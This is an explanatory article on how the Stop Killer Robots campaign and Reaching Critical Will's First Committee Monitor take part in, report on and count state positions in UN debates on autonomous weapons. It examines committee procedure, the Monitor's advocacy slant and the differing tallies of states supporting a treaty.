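# Stop Killer Robots and the monitoring of UN First Committee debates on autonomous weapons

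## The First Committee and how campaigners take part in it

The First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. It meets in New York every October and early November, and all 193 UN member states may speak and vote in it. Since 2013 campaigners have used its sessions to press for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which they call "killer robots". Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The campaigners' coalition, Stop Killer Robots, wants a "legally binding instrument", the term UN documents use for a treaty or a protocol to a treaty, rather than a political declaration. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, also attends and publishes a weekly report on the session, the First Committee Monitor.

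### From general debate to the second vote

The committee works in three phases. States begin with a general debate, in which each gives its views on the whole field, from nuclear weapons to small arms. Thematic discussions follow, one cluster of subjects at a time, and states introduce their draft resolutions. In the last phase the committee "takes action", which is UN language for deciding on each draft. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025) contains the provisional timetable for 2026:

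| Stage | Planned dates, 2026 | Meetings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation of work | 1 October | 1 | States settle the programme and debate working methods |
| General debate | 5–14 October | 9 | States speak on all agenda items |
| Deadline for drafts | 15 October, noon | – | States submit draft resolutions and decisions |
| Thematic discussions | 15–28 October | 15 | States debate by subject; officials and independent experts join panels |
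| Action on drafts | 30 October–6 November | 6 | States explain their votes and vote |

In the action phase, the committee acts on the drafts cluster by cluster. Before voting on a cluster starts, a delegation may give an explanation of vote, a short speech on the reasons for its vote. The UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025) opens with the chair calling for such speeches on the seventh cluster, disarmament machinery. A state that dislikes one paragraph of a draft can ask for a separate vote on it, as Russia did in 2025 on a draft about convening a special session on disarmament. The committee kept the paragraph by 156 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions, and then adopted the whole draft without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's voting record.

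The committee only recommends texts to the General Assembly, which makes the final decision some weeks later, usually in December. The same states sit in both bodies, so the Assembly's result tends to match the committee's. The paragraph that Russia had challenged passed in the Assembly by 160 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions. In 2025 the committee sent the Assembly 60 draft resolutions and four draft decisions, including a text on autonomous weapons.

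### A majority in New York, consensus in Geneva

A draft passes in the committee if more states vote for it than against it; abstentions do not count. A single state can therefore force a vote but cannot block a draft on its own. In 2025, for example, the United States asked for a vote on a draft about environmental norms in disarmament agreements, and the committee adopted it by 170 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions.

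Most of the diplomatic work on autonomous weapons has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The same rule applied to preparatory work by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons. The group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", so a single government could hold up even a non-binding paper. The CCW review conference of November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking and to develop regulations by 2028. Russia's opposition had weakened that outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

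Campaigners also care about who can take part. About a third of UN members are not parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* that officials from 96 countries attended the General Assembly's first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, held in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told that meeting that "every voice must be at the table". Human Rights Now's *Humanitarian Disarmament Forum 2025* (2025) records NGOs at the forum complaining of slow progress in the CCW and welcoming processes led by the General Assembly as more inclusive.

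General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but Reaching Critical Will argues in its guide, *UN General Assembly First Committee*, that they can still help to establish norms and that they make governments' positions public. The guide also sharply criticises the committee's habits, describing how delegates read out fixed national positions and a "resolution-generating machine" produces near-identical texts every year.

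The General Assembly can start or finish a treaty that has been blocked in a forum that requires consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from agreeing on the Arms Trade Treaty, and on 2 April the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Stop Killer Robots began its public work that April.

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), a Stop Killer Robots briefing paper, points to Article 8 of the CCW as a way for a majority to start negotiations in Geneva too. On the campaign's reading, any party may propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If a majority (65 or more) agrees, a negotiating conference follows, open to states outside the treaty as well. The campaign told governments that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations.

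### The two organisations

Stop Killer Robots, originally called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of NGOs that launched in April 2013. Human Rights Watch was one of its founders. The coalition said it had more than 250 member organisations in 2024 and more than 270 a year later, in over 70 countries.

Reaching Critical Will is older and covers far more subjects, of which autonomous weapons are one. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a peace organisation founded in 1915, set it up in 1999 to follow UN disarmament meetings, and it has reported on the First Committee since 2002. *E-News, November 2025* (2025) lists the resolutions that Reaching Critical Will says it pressed for, which concern artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command systems, nuclear abolition, landmines and cluster munitions.

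The League belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition and has held a seat on its steering committee, where Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, has represented it. The League and the coalition are separate organisations and sign joint statements individually. But the connection matters to anyone who relies on the Monitor, because its publisher has a declared interest in the treaty that many of the speeches discuss.

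### What NGOs may and may not do

NGOs have one period a year in which to address the committee. For the 2025 session, the committee set aside at least an hour and a half of the general debate for them, on 17 October. According to the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 10th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the chair asked speakers to keep to three and a half minutes and then suspended the meeting, so NGOs addressed the delegates in what the chair called "an informal setting". The first speaker, from a network on small arms, was cut off mid-sentence after about three minutes and thirty seconds. At that length, ninety minutes leaves room for about 25 speeches, on weapons ranging from cluster bombs to spyware.

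NGOs cannot table a draft resolution, amend one or vote. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names the main sponsors of each text, all of which are states. An NGO that wants a sentence in a resolution has to persuade a government to put it there. In the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, states recognised the "valuable contributions" of civil society organisations, alongside those of academia and industry. A note to the 2026 timetable also encourages wide participation by civil society, but neither document gives NGOs any procedural rights.

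Timing also limits what a speech can do. In 2026 the deadline for drafts was noon on 15 October. Article 36, a British NGO, addressed the committee that day, at a meeting scheduled for the afternoon. Sponsors can still revise a draft after the deadline, and in 2025 they orally corrected the text on autonomous weapons, but the NGO period is too late for campaigners to ask for new wording. The speech is better suited to winning votes for an existing text.

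Campaigners therefore do most of their persuading outside the chamber, in meetings with delegates and in writing. Before the debates, Reaching Critical Will publishes a briefing book in which NGOs set out what they want from governments on each subject. PAX (2025), a Dutch peace organisation, refers delegations to that book for details of its own campaigns. During the session, Reaching Critical Will also archives statements and documents, which saves small delegations and absent NGOs much of the time they would spend searching for them.

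### The campaign's own speeches

Yanitra Kumaraguru spoke for the campaign on 17 October 2025, as the third speaker. The written statement, Stop Killer Robots (2025), makes two main requests of states. The first is to urgently begin negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons systems and regulate others, heeding the calls of the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross for such an instrument by 2026. The second is to vote for that year's resolution. Kumaraguru said the campaign "welcomes" the resolution and that states committed to action "must support" it.

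The campaign endorsed the 2025 draft warmly, even though it had wanted more. In a separate appeal, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The draft scheduled no such meeting. In it, states asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". As a coalition without a vote, the campaign had more to gain from a large majority for a modest text than from a quarrel with the text's sponsors.

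In the speech, Kumaraguru cited AI decision support systems in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen as proof of present harm. Such systems sort data or propose targets for people to act on, so they are not, by themselves, autonomous weapons systems. The campaign argues that the pursuit of speed erodes human control in both cases. That is plausible, but the harm it named came mostly from a related technology. Stop Killer Robots (2024) had used similar evidence in the previous year's speech, which opened with reports of Israel's military AI tools in Gaza. By August 2026 the campaign was claiming more directly that armies were deploying autonomous weapons systems on the battlefield, and gave Ukraine as its example.

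The time limit also led to cuts. Kumaraguru finished in a little over three minutes, and the transcript lacks several passages of the written version, including a quotation from the Secretary-General's warning to the Security Council about leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm. Anyone who quotes these speeches should check whether they have the written version or the transcript.

The campaign's demand has changed since its early years. An undated notice by ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reports an earlier speech to the committee in which the campaign asked only for "fully autonomous weapons" to "be prohibited through an international treaty". The campaign now asks for a two-tier approach that would prohibit some systems, including those that target people, and regulate the rest. This is closer to what many governments say they could accept. For the 2026 session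 it made a narrower request, asking states to use the First Committee to declare their support for negotiations and their intention to begin them urgently, and then to agree on a mandate in Geneva that November. It argued that one year of negotiation would be enough.

### Side events

Side events are meetings that governments, UN bodies or NGOs hold around the official session, often over lunch. They cannot make decisions, but they allow questions and let speakers talk for more than three and a half minutes. On 23 October 2025 the Netherlands held one on the work of the GGE, and the speaker was its ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a briefing on the group's response to the ethical, legal and humanitarian problems of these weapons. The event gave New York diplomats from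 countries outside the CCW a chance to question the person running the Geneva talks.

Acheson spoke at two others during the same session, one on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in the military use of AI and one on recent initiatives to bring the UN's Women, Peace and Security agenda into disarmament. Bias is directly relevant to the campaign's case because a system that selects human targets from data may reproduce the prejudices in that data.

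### Joint statements by NGOs

NGOs share speaking slots because there are so few. One organisation drafts a statement, others endorse it, and one person, who may not belong to the drafting organisation, reads it out for all of them. For example, Melissa Bushi of Pace University delivered the *Joint CSO statement to the UNGA on the Environment, peace and security* (2026), which the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS) had drafted. Campaign staff also read statements on wider subjects. UNA-UK records that Farah Bogani of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots delivered one on race and intersectionality for 86 organisations.

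The statement on humanitarian disarmament, the approach that judges weapons by the harm they do to people, is the broadest of these texts. NGOs delivered it again in October 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) appeared on 19 October. Different speakers have read earlier editions. A Control Arms speaker read the *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament* (2022) on behalf of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, with 127 endorsements. Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada read the 2024 *Joint Civil Society Statement* for 93 organisations and coalitions, and Bonnie Docherty of the Harvard clinic read the 2025 *Joint Civil Society Statement* for nearly 100.

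A statement signed by so many groups has little room for the concerns of any one of them. In 2024 the signatories noted growing momentum towards negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Humanitarian Disarmament* (2025) has one sentence on the subject, in which the signatories complain that progress on a treaty is not keeping pace with technology. The rest deals with withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition treaties and the defence of international law. Its list of signatories has five campaigns at the top, including Stop Killer Robots, and more than ninety organisations underneath, including the Women's League, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand. Because a coalition, its founder and its national branch each count once, the total is a poor measure of how many independent groups support the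 text, though it is a fair measure of how widely the text circulated.

Statements on narrower subjects can make more specific demands. Caitlin Travers of Article 36 read the organisation's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2026) on behalf of 85 organisations and coalitions. Most of it concerned drone attacks on civilians in Sudan, Ukraine, Gaza and Haiti, but one of its demands was that states "move urgently to legal negotiations on autonomous weapons systems". Organisations addressing the committee about drones thus endorsed the killer robots campaign's central demand two weeks before voting was due to begin.

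## The First Committee Monitor and how it reports state positions

The First Committee Monitor is published in weekly editions that make up one volume a year. Volume 22, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2024), had six editions. The first appeared on 4 October 2024, three days before the session opened, and the rest followed every Saturday from 12 October to 9 November. Volume 23, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2025), followed the same weekly schedule from 6 October 2025. Each edition after the first covers the week just ended, so a speech given on a Tuesday can be reported and commented on by the weekend.

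It is unclear whether a volume for the 2026 session followed. Ray Acheson told supporters at the end of 2025 that Reaching Critical Will was "struggling". *December 2025 E-News* (Acheson, 2025) announced that Acheson's colleague Emma Bjertén would leave in March 2026 because of budget cuts at the parent organisation.

### Who writes it

Each edition opens with an editorial, usually by Acheson, followed by reports on individual subjects. Volume 21, number 3 of Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), dated 14 October 2023, has sixteen such reports, on subjects from nuclear weapons to youth and education. Acheson's editorial takes up eight pages, more than five of them on the Hamas attack of 7 October and Israel's response. The edition covers autonomous weapons in about two pages. The proportions were similar in the edition of 2 November 2024, where nuclear weapons fill twelve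 pages and autonomous weapons two. That edition also covers side events, including one that Bolton (2024) reported on for Pace University in *Disability and Diplomacy*.

Specialists from NGOs write many of the subject reports. In the October 2023 edition, Paul Meyer of ICT4Peace covered cyber security, Jessica West of Project Ploughshares covered outer space, and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots covered autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots has contributed more than once. In an undated account of one session, it reports that its staff supplied articles for the Monitor and a chapter of the briefing book that precedes it.

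The campaign for a treaty has therefore written the Monitor's account of how governments respond to the campaign. The Monitor discloses this in its bylines, and its cover describes the contents as "civil society perspectives". But West and Connolly also report on their own side's speeches. West's article describes a joint NGO statement that West had delivered, and Connolly's ends with the campaign's address to the committee and its appeal to governments to negotiate. Connolly switches from the third person to "we" in the last paragraph.

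### What goes with it

The Monitor makes most sense when read alongside three companion resources. The first to appear each year is the briefing book. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Briefing Book 2025* (2025) gives a short overview of each subject along with the NGOs' recommendations. Contributors to the 2023 book included campaigns such as Stop Killer Robots, as well as King's College London and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington (Reaching Critical Will, 2023).

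Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013) is an archive of speeches, sorted by stage of the session and then by speaker, with a separate heading for NGOs. The archive is the best check on the Monitor, since a reader can compare a quotation with the text the delegation submitted.

The table of drafts and votes is the driest of the three and the least affected by opinion. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists, for each text, the states that asked for a vote, the states that explained their votes, and the totals in the committee and the General Assembly. For the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, it records eleven separate votes on paragraphs. Between 149 and 154 states took part in each of those votes, compared with 169 in the vote on the whole text, so a lower "yes" total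 for a paragraph is partly due to absences. The table does not show how each state voted, and its many typing errors suggest that someone compiled it in a hurry.

### Coverage in 2013, 2023 and 2025

Autonomous weapons were a new subject for the committee in 2013. The campaign contributed a chapter, "Fully autonomous weapons", to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee briefing book 2013* (2013). According to Reaching Critical Will's *October 2013 E-News* (2013), the programme was co-hosting side events on subjects including these weapons while producing the Monitor. Acheson's *The humanitarian imperative* (2013), which opened the second edition that year, began with "several delegations" that had offered words of hope and "countless delegations" that had condemned weapons of mass destruction, without naming or counting them. The campaign's *More states speak out at UN* (Stop Killer Robots,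 2013) counted 16 countries that had raised autonomous weapons.

Ten years later the coverage was far more specific. Connolly's report of October 2023 leads with Austria, which had just tabled the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, and names ten of its co-sponsors. It then attributes positions to individual delegations:

| Position | Delegations named |
|---|---|
| New international rules | Kiribati, Equatorial Guinea, Venezuela, Colombia, Haiti, Palestine |
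| Human control over the use of force | Costa Rica, Haiti, Kiribati, Palestine, Colombia |
| Continued work in the GGE | Belgium, Brazil, Israel, France |
| Not party to the CCW, but spoke on the subject | Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati, Vanuatu |

The quotations show differences that the grouping does not show. Kiribati, Equatorial Guinea and Palestine all wanted new law, but they differed on what it should do. Kiribati wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any designed or used to target people. Equatorial Guinea spoke of binding rules to "regulate" autonomous weapons, and Palestine of a complete ban on those that people cannot meaningfully control.

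Connolly wrote that "a number of states" had declared support for new rules, "some for the first time", but gave no totals and did not identify the newcomers. Connolly quoted several supporters of new rules at some length, but covered the four states that favoured continuing the GGE in one sentence, without a quotation. Belgium, one of the four, co-sponsored the Austrian resolution, though a reader might assume that all four opposed it. More than two weeks before the committee voted on the resolution, Connolly wrote that it "will mandate" the Secretary-General to collect views.

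By 2025 Acheson's editorials treated autonomous weapons as part of a larger worry about military AI. In the 18 October edition, Acheson (2025), in *Disrupting the Cadence of Catastrophe*, quoted Palestine's warning that AI-assisted systems, including autonomous weapons, can speed up targeting and lengthen target lists. A week later, in *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*, Acheson (2025) gave the subject half a sentence, mentioning "grave concerns" about autonomous weapons before turning to AI in nuclear command systems. Acheson wrote that "more delegations than ever" were worried about the nuclear issue, but gave no figure for that year or any earlier one. Part of the contrast with 2023 arises because the 2023 source is a subject report, which has more room for detail than an editorial. Still, a reader of only the 2025 editorials would learn little about which governments wanted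 a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The editorials were also selective about resolutions. On 25 October Acheson described Mexico's draft on AI in nuclear command at length and told all states to support it, but objected that it did not necessarily rule out AI in those systems. Reaching Critical Will had lobbied for this and other texts. The Netherlands put forward a broader draft on military AI at the same session. In a speech recorded by UN Transcripts, its delegate claimed 63 co-sponsors and proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Acheson's editorials of 18 October, 25 October and 1 November do not mention the Dutch draft.

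### Russia in the Monitor and in the transcript

In *Tech Won't Save Us*, published in the edition of 1 November, Acheson (2025) reported Russia's view, expressed in late October 2025, that there were no convincing arguments for limiting any weapon system that uses AI. Acheson then quoted Russia as saying that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights were not a "sufficient condition for the introduction of additional restrictive and prohibitive regimes". Before presenting either remark, Acheson wrote that Russia and the United States appeared to be "moving full steam ahead", with disregard for every legal, political and moral concern.

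Russia had also spoken in the debate on conventional weapons on 24 October. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate first affirmed Russia's commitment to its CCW obligations and called for more countries to join the treaty and for all parties to implement it in good faith. He or she then welcomed the "meaningful work" of the GGE on autonomous weapons. None of this appears in Acheson's editorials of 25 October or 1 November.

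Acheson did not necessarily cut these lines from a speech. The remarks quoted in the 1 November editorial may come from a different speech, because the editorial covers the following week's debates and does not name the meeting at which Russia made them. Still, the two accounts leave very different impressions. A reader of the editorial learns that Russia rejects new restrictions, but not that it approves of the GGE, where it can block a text. A reader of the speech's opening might take Russia for a willing partner. Both the rejection and the approval are part of Russia's position, and Acheson chose the more informative part.

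UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025) also contains errors. The software rendered LAWS, the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems, as "laws", so Russia appears to welcome work on "the use of laws by the GGE", although the full name follows and makes the meaning clear. The software also misspelled the name of Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor. A notice above the text warns that it may contain errors and is not an official UN record. If a delegate spoke in Russian, the English text presumably follows the interpreter, which is another reason not to rest an argument on a single word.

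In the same editorial, Acheson quoted the US delegation as calling efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The remark concerned the governance of AI in general, but a hurried reader could take it as a statement on autonomous weapons, because the passage starts with a decade of UN work on them. The US explanation of vote on the autonomous weapons resolution is a safer source for the US position on those weapons.

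Even the Monitor's choice of verbs conveys opinion. It wrote that the United States "asserted" its view but that Mexico "pointed out" that talk of efficiency encourages militarisation, which treats Mexico's claim as true. Acheson also stated as fact that AI had aided genocide and war crimes wherever armed forces had used it, and drew on their own talk at a side event that week.

### How far to rely on it

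Reaching Critical Will is open about being an advocate. *The First Committee Must Act for Disarmament Now* (Acheson 2025) describes the programme's work at the session as "advocacy, archiving, monitoring, and reporting", with advocacy first. The bias mostly affects which material the Monitor includes and the commentary on it. The Monitor's quotations are good evidence of what named states said, but the Monitor is weak evidence of how many states agree or what opponents think. Other records fill some of these gaps.

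| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The Monitor | Notable positions, with quotations, within days | Whole speeches, or reliable numbers of supporters and opponents |
| Reaching Critical Will's table of votes | Totals, including those on single paragraphs, and who explained a vote | How each state voted |
| UN press releases | The main results of a meeting, and speakers' views in summary | The exact wording of most speeches |
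| Machine-made transcripts | Nearly everything a delegate said, in order | Dependable names, abbreviations and quotations |
| Official verbatim records | The full text of the meeting, in a form fit to quote | What states said in negotiations outside the room |
| Official vote lists | Each state's vote, by name | The reasons for it, or a state's view on a treaty |

UN press officers also select what to report. For the meeting of 1 November 2023, they put a warning from Egypt about algorithms and killing into the headline of the United Nations release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). They usually paraphrase each speaker in a paragraph, as in the United Nations release on the outer space debate that October. This gives a fairer spread of views than the Monitor but loses the exact wording, which often defines a state's position on autonomous weapons.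 In October 2023, according to the United Nations verbatim record, Australia said it wanted the GGE to "elaborate prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons systems". A summary could fairly list Australia as a supporter of the GGE or as a supporter of prohibitions, but a reader could not learn from either label, or from the passage itself, whether Australia wanted a treaty.

The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record and authoritative account of the first vote on autonomous weapons, including the speeches in which states explained their votes. The Monitor is still the better place to begin, because it picks out the few speeches on autonomous weapons from a session on every kind of weapon. The speech itself is the better source to cite for a state's position.

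### Reaching Critical Will's complaint about the committee

Reaching Critical Will, the monitor's publisher, has a low opinion of the proceedings it reports. In its guide to the committee, it describes a "resolution-generating machine", which it attributes to instructions from capitals. It argues that governments generally require their delegates to "toe the party line", so speakers barely acknowledge one another's arguments. It also blames states that reject what the majority has agreed and vote against resolutions that could otherwise pass by consensus. In 2013 Acheson was already calling the committee's outlook "typically repetitive and often grim". The editorial of 25 October 2025 ends with the question of Equatorial Guinea's delegate, who asked why the committee met every year if everything stayed the same.

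The 2025 list of drafts supports some of this. It has separate texts on "Nuclear disarmament", "Reducing nuclear danger" and "Ethical imperatives for a nuclear-weapon-free world", among many others on nuclear weapons. But repetition is also useful, because votes on a similar text every autumn show when a government changes its position. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have relied on yearly resolutions since 2023.

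Impatience with repetition may also affect what the Monitor prints. Connolly remarked twice in the October 2023 report that some states were speaking, or supporting new rules, for the first time. A government that repeats its statement from the previous year is less likely to be mentioned, so its absence from an edition is no sign that its position has changed. Readers can check its position in the archive of statements.

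## How the campaign counts states that support a treaty

In the autumn of 2026 Stop Killer Robots and its research team, Automated Decision Research, were using four different figures for state support. The largest came from a vote and appears in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that supported a legally binding instrument in general and 76 that were willing to start negotiations from the text the GGE had drafted. The fourth figure appeared in November, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures do not contradict one another, because each counts states that did something different.

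| Tally, autumn 2026 | States | What a state did to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the resolution | 163 | Voted yes; only UN members can |
| General support for a legally binding instrument | 130 | Expressed support at any time since monitoring began |
| Support at the review conference | 98 | The headline gives no rule |
| Support for negotiating from the GGE's text | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | Declared this, alone or through a group |
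| Joint statement by states, led by Brazil | 47 | Endorsed one agreed text |

### States that raised the subject

Stop Killer Robots' oldest tally records only whether a state talked about autonomous weapons. Of the 16 states it counted at the First Committee in 2013, nine had never spoken publicly on the subject before. The campaign printed the relevant passages, so anyone can check the count. It also warned that more states may have spoken, because some speeches were not online.

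The passages show that the number is a poor measure of states' policies. Costa Rica was the only one of the 16 to mention prohibition, and it asked states to consider national moratoria first and eventually "discuss" prohibition. Egypt wanted regulations in place before anyone developed or deployed such weapons. The United Kingdom and the United States are on the list because they called the CCW a suitable forum for discussion. Pakistan had called for a ban at the UN Human Rights Council that May, but in its First Committee speeches it asked for international regulation.

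The number of speakers then grew. Stop Killer Robots counted 23 states at the 2014 session and more than 30 in 2015, along with five groups of states. Between 2013 and the 2015 session, 62 states spoke on the subject in at least one UN forum. These counts are good evidence of rising attention, but they include opponents of a treaty as well as supporters.

### States that called for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots kept a separate list of governments that wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", its term at the time. *Country Views on Killer Robots* listed nine governments in March 2016. Ten more called for a ban at meetings that April and December, bringing the total to 19 in the 2017 edition. The list grew to 26 in the April 2018 edition, 28 in the November 2018 edition, and 30 in the 2020 edition. Two of the 30, the Holy See and Palestine, are not UN members and cannot vote in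 the First Committee.

The campaign lists each state with the date on which its government called for a ban. Every state on the 2016 list was still there in 2020, even where the evidence was old. Bolivia's call for a ban in April 2015, for example, was still its only comment on the subject by 2020. The lists also contained errors. In April 2018 the campaign named Uganda as a state seeking a ban but left it off the accompanying list of 85 countries that had spoken about the weapons. It had corrected this by 2020.

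Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) surveyed the 97 countries that had publicly set out views since 2013 and found the same 30 in favour of a ban. This is weak confirmation of the campaign's count, since a member of Human Rights Watch's staff had coordinated the campaign. The survey's country entries are more useful because they show how the researchers decided which states counted as supporters, based on public statements and attendance at eight CCW meetings between 2014 and 2019.

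The count is strict in some cases. Canada's prime minister told the foreign minister in December 2019 to advance international efforts to ban the weapons, but Canada is not among the 30 states counted because its officials had not backed a new treaty in the talks. Belgium is not among them either, although its parliament had endorsed a ban on use. Croatia doubted that existing law was adequate but had not asked for new law.

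Human Rights Watch interprets other states' statements more generously. It counts Colombia among the 30, though Colombia's entry describes a call for a treaty to retain "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treats this as a call for a ban because it defines a ban as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control. For Brazil, it quotes a statement that certain systems "will prove to be incompatible" with international law, which is a legal prediction and not, by itself, a request for a ban. Another researcher using the same speeches might have counted 28 or 33 states.

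### From "ban" to "legally binding instrument"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) told the First Committee that there were three possible outcomes in Geneva: a protocol banning autonomous weapons, a protocol restricting them, or no new protocol. Its list at the time was only for states that wanted a ban. The newer count covers states that support a legally binding instrument, which could be either kind of protocol, so it also includes governments that want to regulate the weapons without banning them. Equatorial Guinea, which called for rules to "regulate" these weapons, qualifies for the newer count but not the older list.

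The largest group affected was the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 125 members, most of them developing countries. In 2018 it called for an instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations". The campaign kept the movement separate from its list of ban states and encouraged members to make their own statements. But the campaign's description of the movement's position became stronger over time. In April 2018 the campaign wrote that the movement wanted "prohibitions or restrictions", and in March 2020 it said the movement and its members had "continued to call for a ban".

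Human Rights Watch (2021), in a study with Harvard's human rights clinic, inferred support for new law from combinations of remarks. Of 46 states that spoke in the talks it examined, at least 30 used the term "human control". Some, such as Austria, explicitly proposed a legal duty to keep that control. The researchers counted many others as implicit supporters of the duty because they had stressed human control and called for a binding instrument in the same speech. That is a fair reading of what those governments probably want, but they had not linked the two points themselves.

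The wider definition explains only part of the growth from 30 to 130, because many governments have also taken up the subject since 2020. Only 97 countries had publicly stated a position by then, and at least 11 of those now oppose a treaty. So at least 44 of today's 130 supporters had not stated their own position by 2020, though some may have belonged to a group that had.

### The state positions database

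Automated Decision Research now keeps the main count. Stop Killer Robots describes it as the coalition's monitoring and research team, created in 2021 partly to track support for a legally binding instrument. Its database has a page for each state and lists each one as a supporter, an opponent or undeclared.

*The Political Landscape* (2025) lists 129 of 195 countries as in favour, 12 as opposed and 54 as undecided in April 2025. The following January, Fleck (2026) reported 127 in favour, 12 opposed and 53 undecided in *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*. Fleck's figures add up to only 192 countries, so the apparent loss of two supporters probably comes from a chart based on an incomplete or older copy of the data. By September 2026 the number of supporters was 130.

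The total has therefore hardly moved since early 2025. It is also cumulative, like the old ban list, because Automated Decision Research counts states that have expressed support "since our monitoring began". A government that backed a treaty years ago and has been silent since counts the same as one that pressed for negotiations last month.

The list of opponents has changed more. In March 2020 the campaign named eight: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fleck's list of twelve omits France and Turkey and adds Belarus, Estonia, India, Japan, North Korea and Poland. India, North Korea and Belarus belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, so the database evidently does not assign the movement's position to every member.

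Opponents also speak disproportionately often in the talks. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session. Half of them supported a legally binding instrument, compared with two-thirds of all countries in the database. Eight did not support one, and five had declared no position. By the last morning of the final session, which ended on 4 September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more, and all three are on Fleck's list of opponents.

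Stop Killer Robots (2024) warned that its short summaries of governments' submissions to the UN Secretary-General could not convey the nuance of each position and might contain translation errors. It referred readers in doubt to the database's page for the state concerned. Readers who doubt the database's totals can also check them against these pages.

### The 98 states of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day the review conference opened, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cited the campaign's figure of 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. By the middle of the week, the campaign's headline gave the number as 98. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), put the number that had backed binding rules at around 100.

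It is unclear which states the 98 includes. The campaign may have counted the CCW parties among its 130 supporters, or only the states that declared support during the first days of the conference. Either count would be below 130. Some of the CCW's 128 parties firmly oppose new law, and some states that support it, such as Kiribati and Haiti, had still not joined the CCW in 2023.

The headline's phrase "at mid-point" suggests that the 98 are states whose support was declared at the conference, since a count of parties already in the database would not depend on how far the meeting had progressed. If so, the 98 must include many states that let a group speak for them, because only 49 countries took the floor at the GGE's session that March, whether for themselves or on behalf of others. Either way, the smaller figure is not evidence that 32 governments changed their minds within a week.

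News reports also confused support for a treaty with support for a ban. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a "legally binding ban". Fleck likewise described the database's supporters of a legally binding instrument as supporters of a ban. Some of these states do want a ban, but others want rules on how armed forces may use the weapons. The campaign's own two-tier approach includes both.

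### China as a hard case

On 13 April 2018, China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. The campaign added China to its ban list the same day, with an asterisk and a footnote noting this scope. By 2020 the campaign also specified that China's call excluded development and production. Human Rights Watch kept China among the 30 states calling for a ban but noted that China had not explicitly repeated its call since 2018. Human Rights Watch found the exclusion unsurprising because China was so advanced in pursuing these weapons.

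China's later statements meet the broader test, though with a condition. In an October 2025 speech to the First Committee, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* interprets this condition as prior consensus on definitions and scope. Because the CCW works by consensus, such a condition would let the United States or Russia influence when China's support takes effect.

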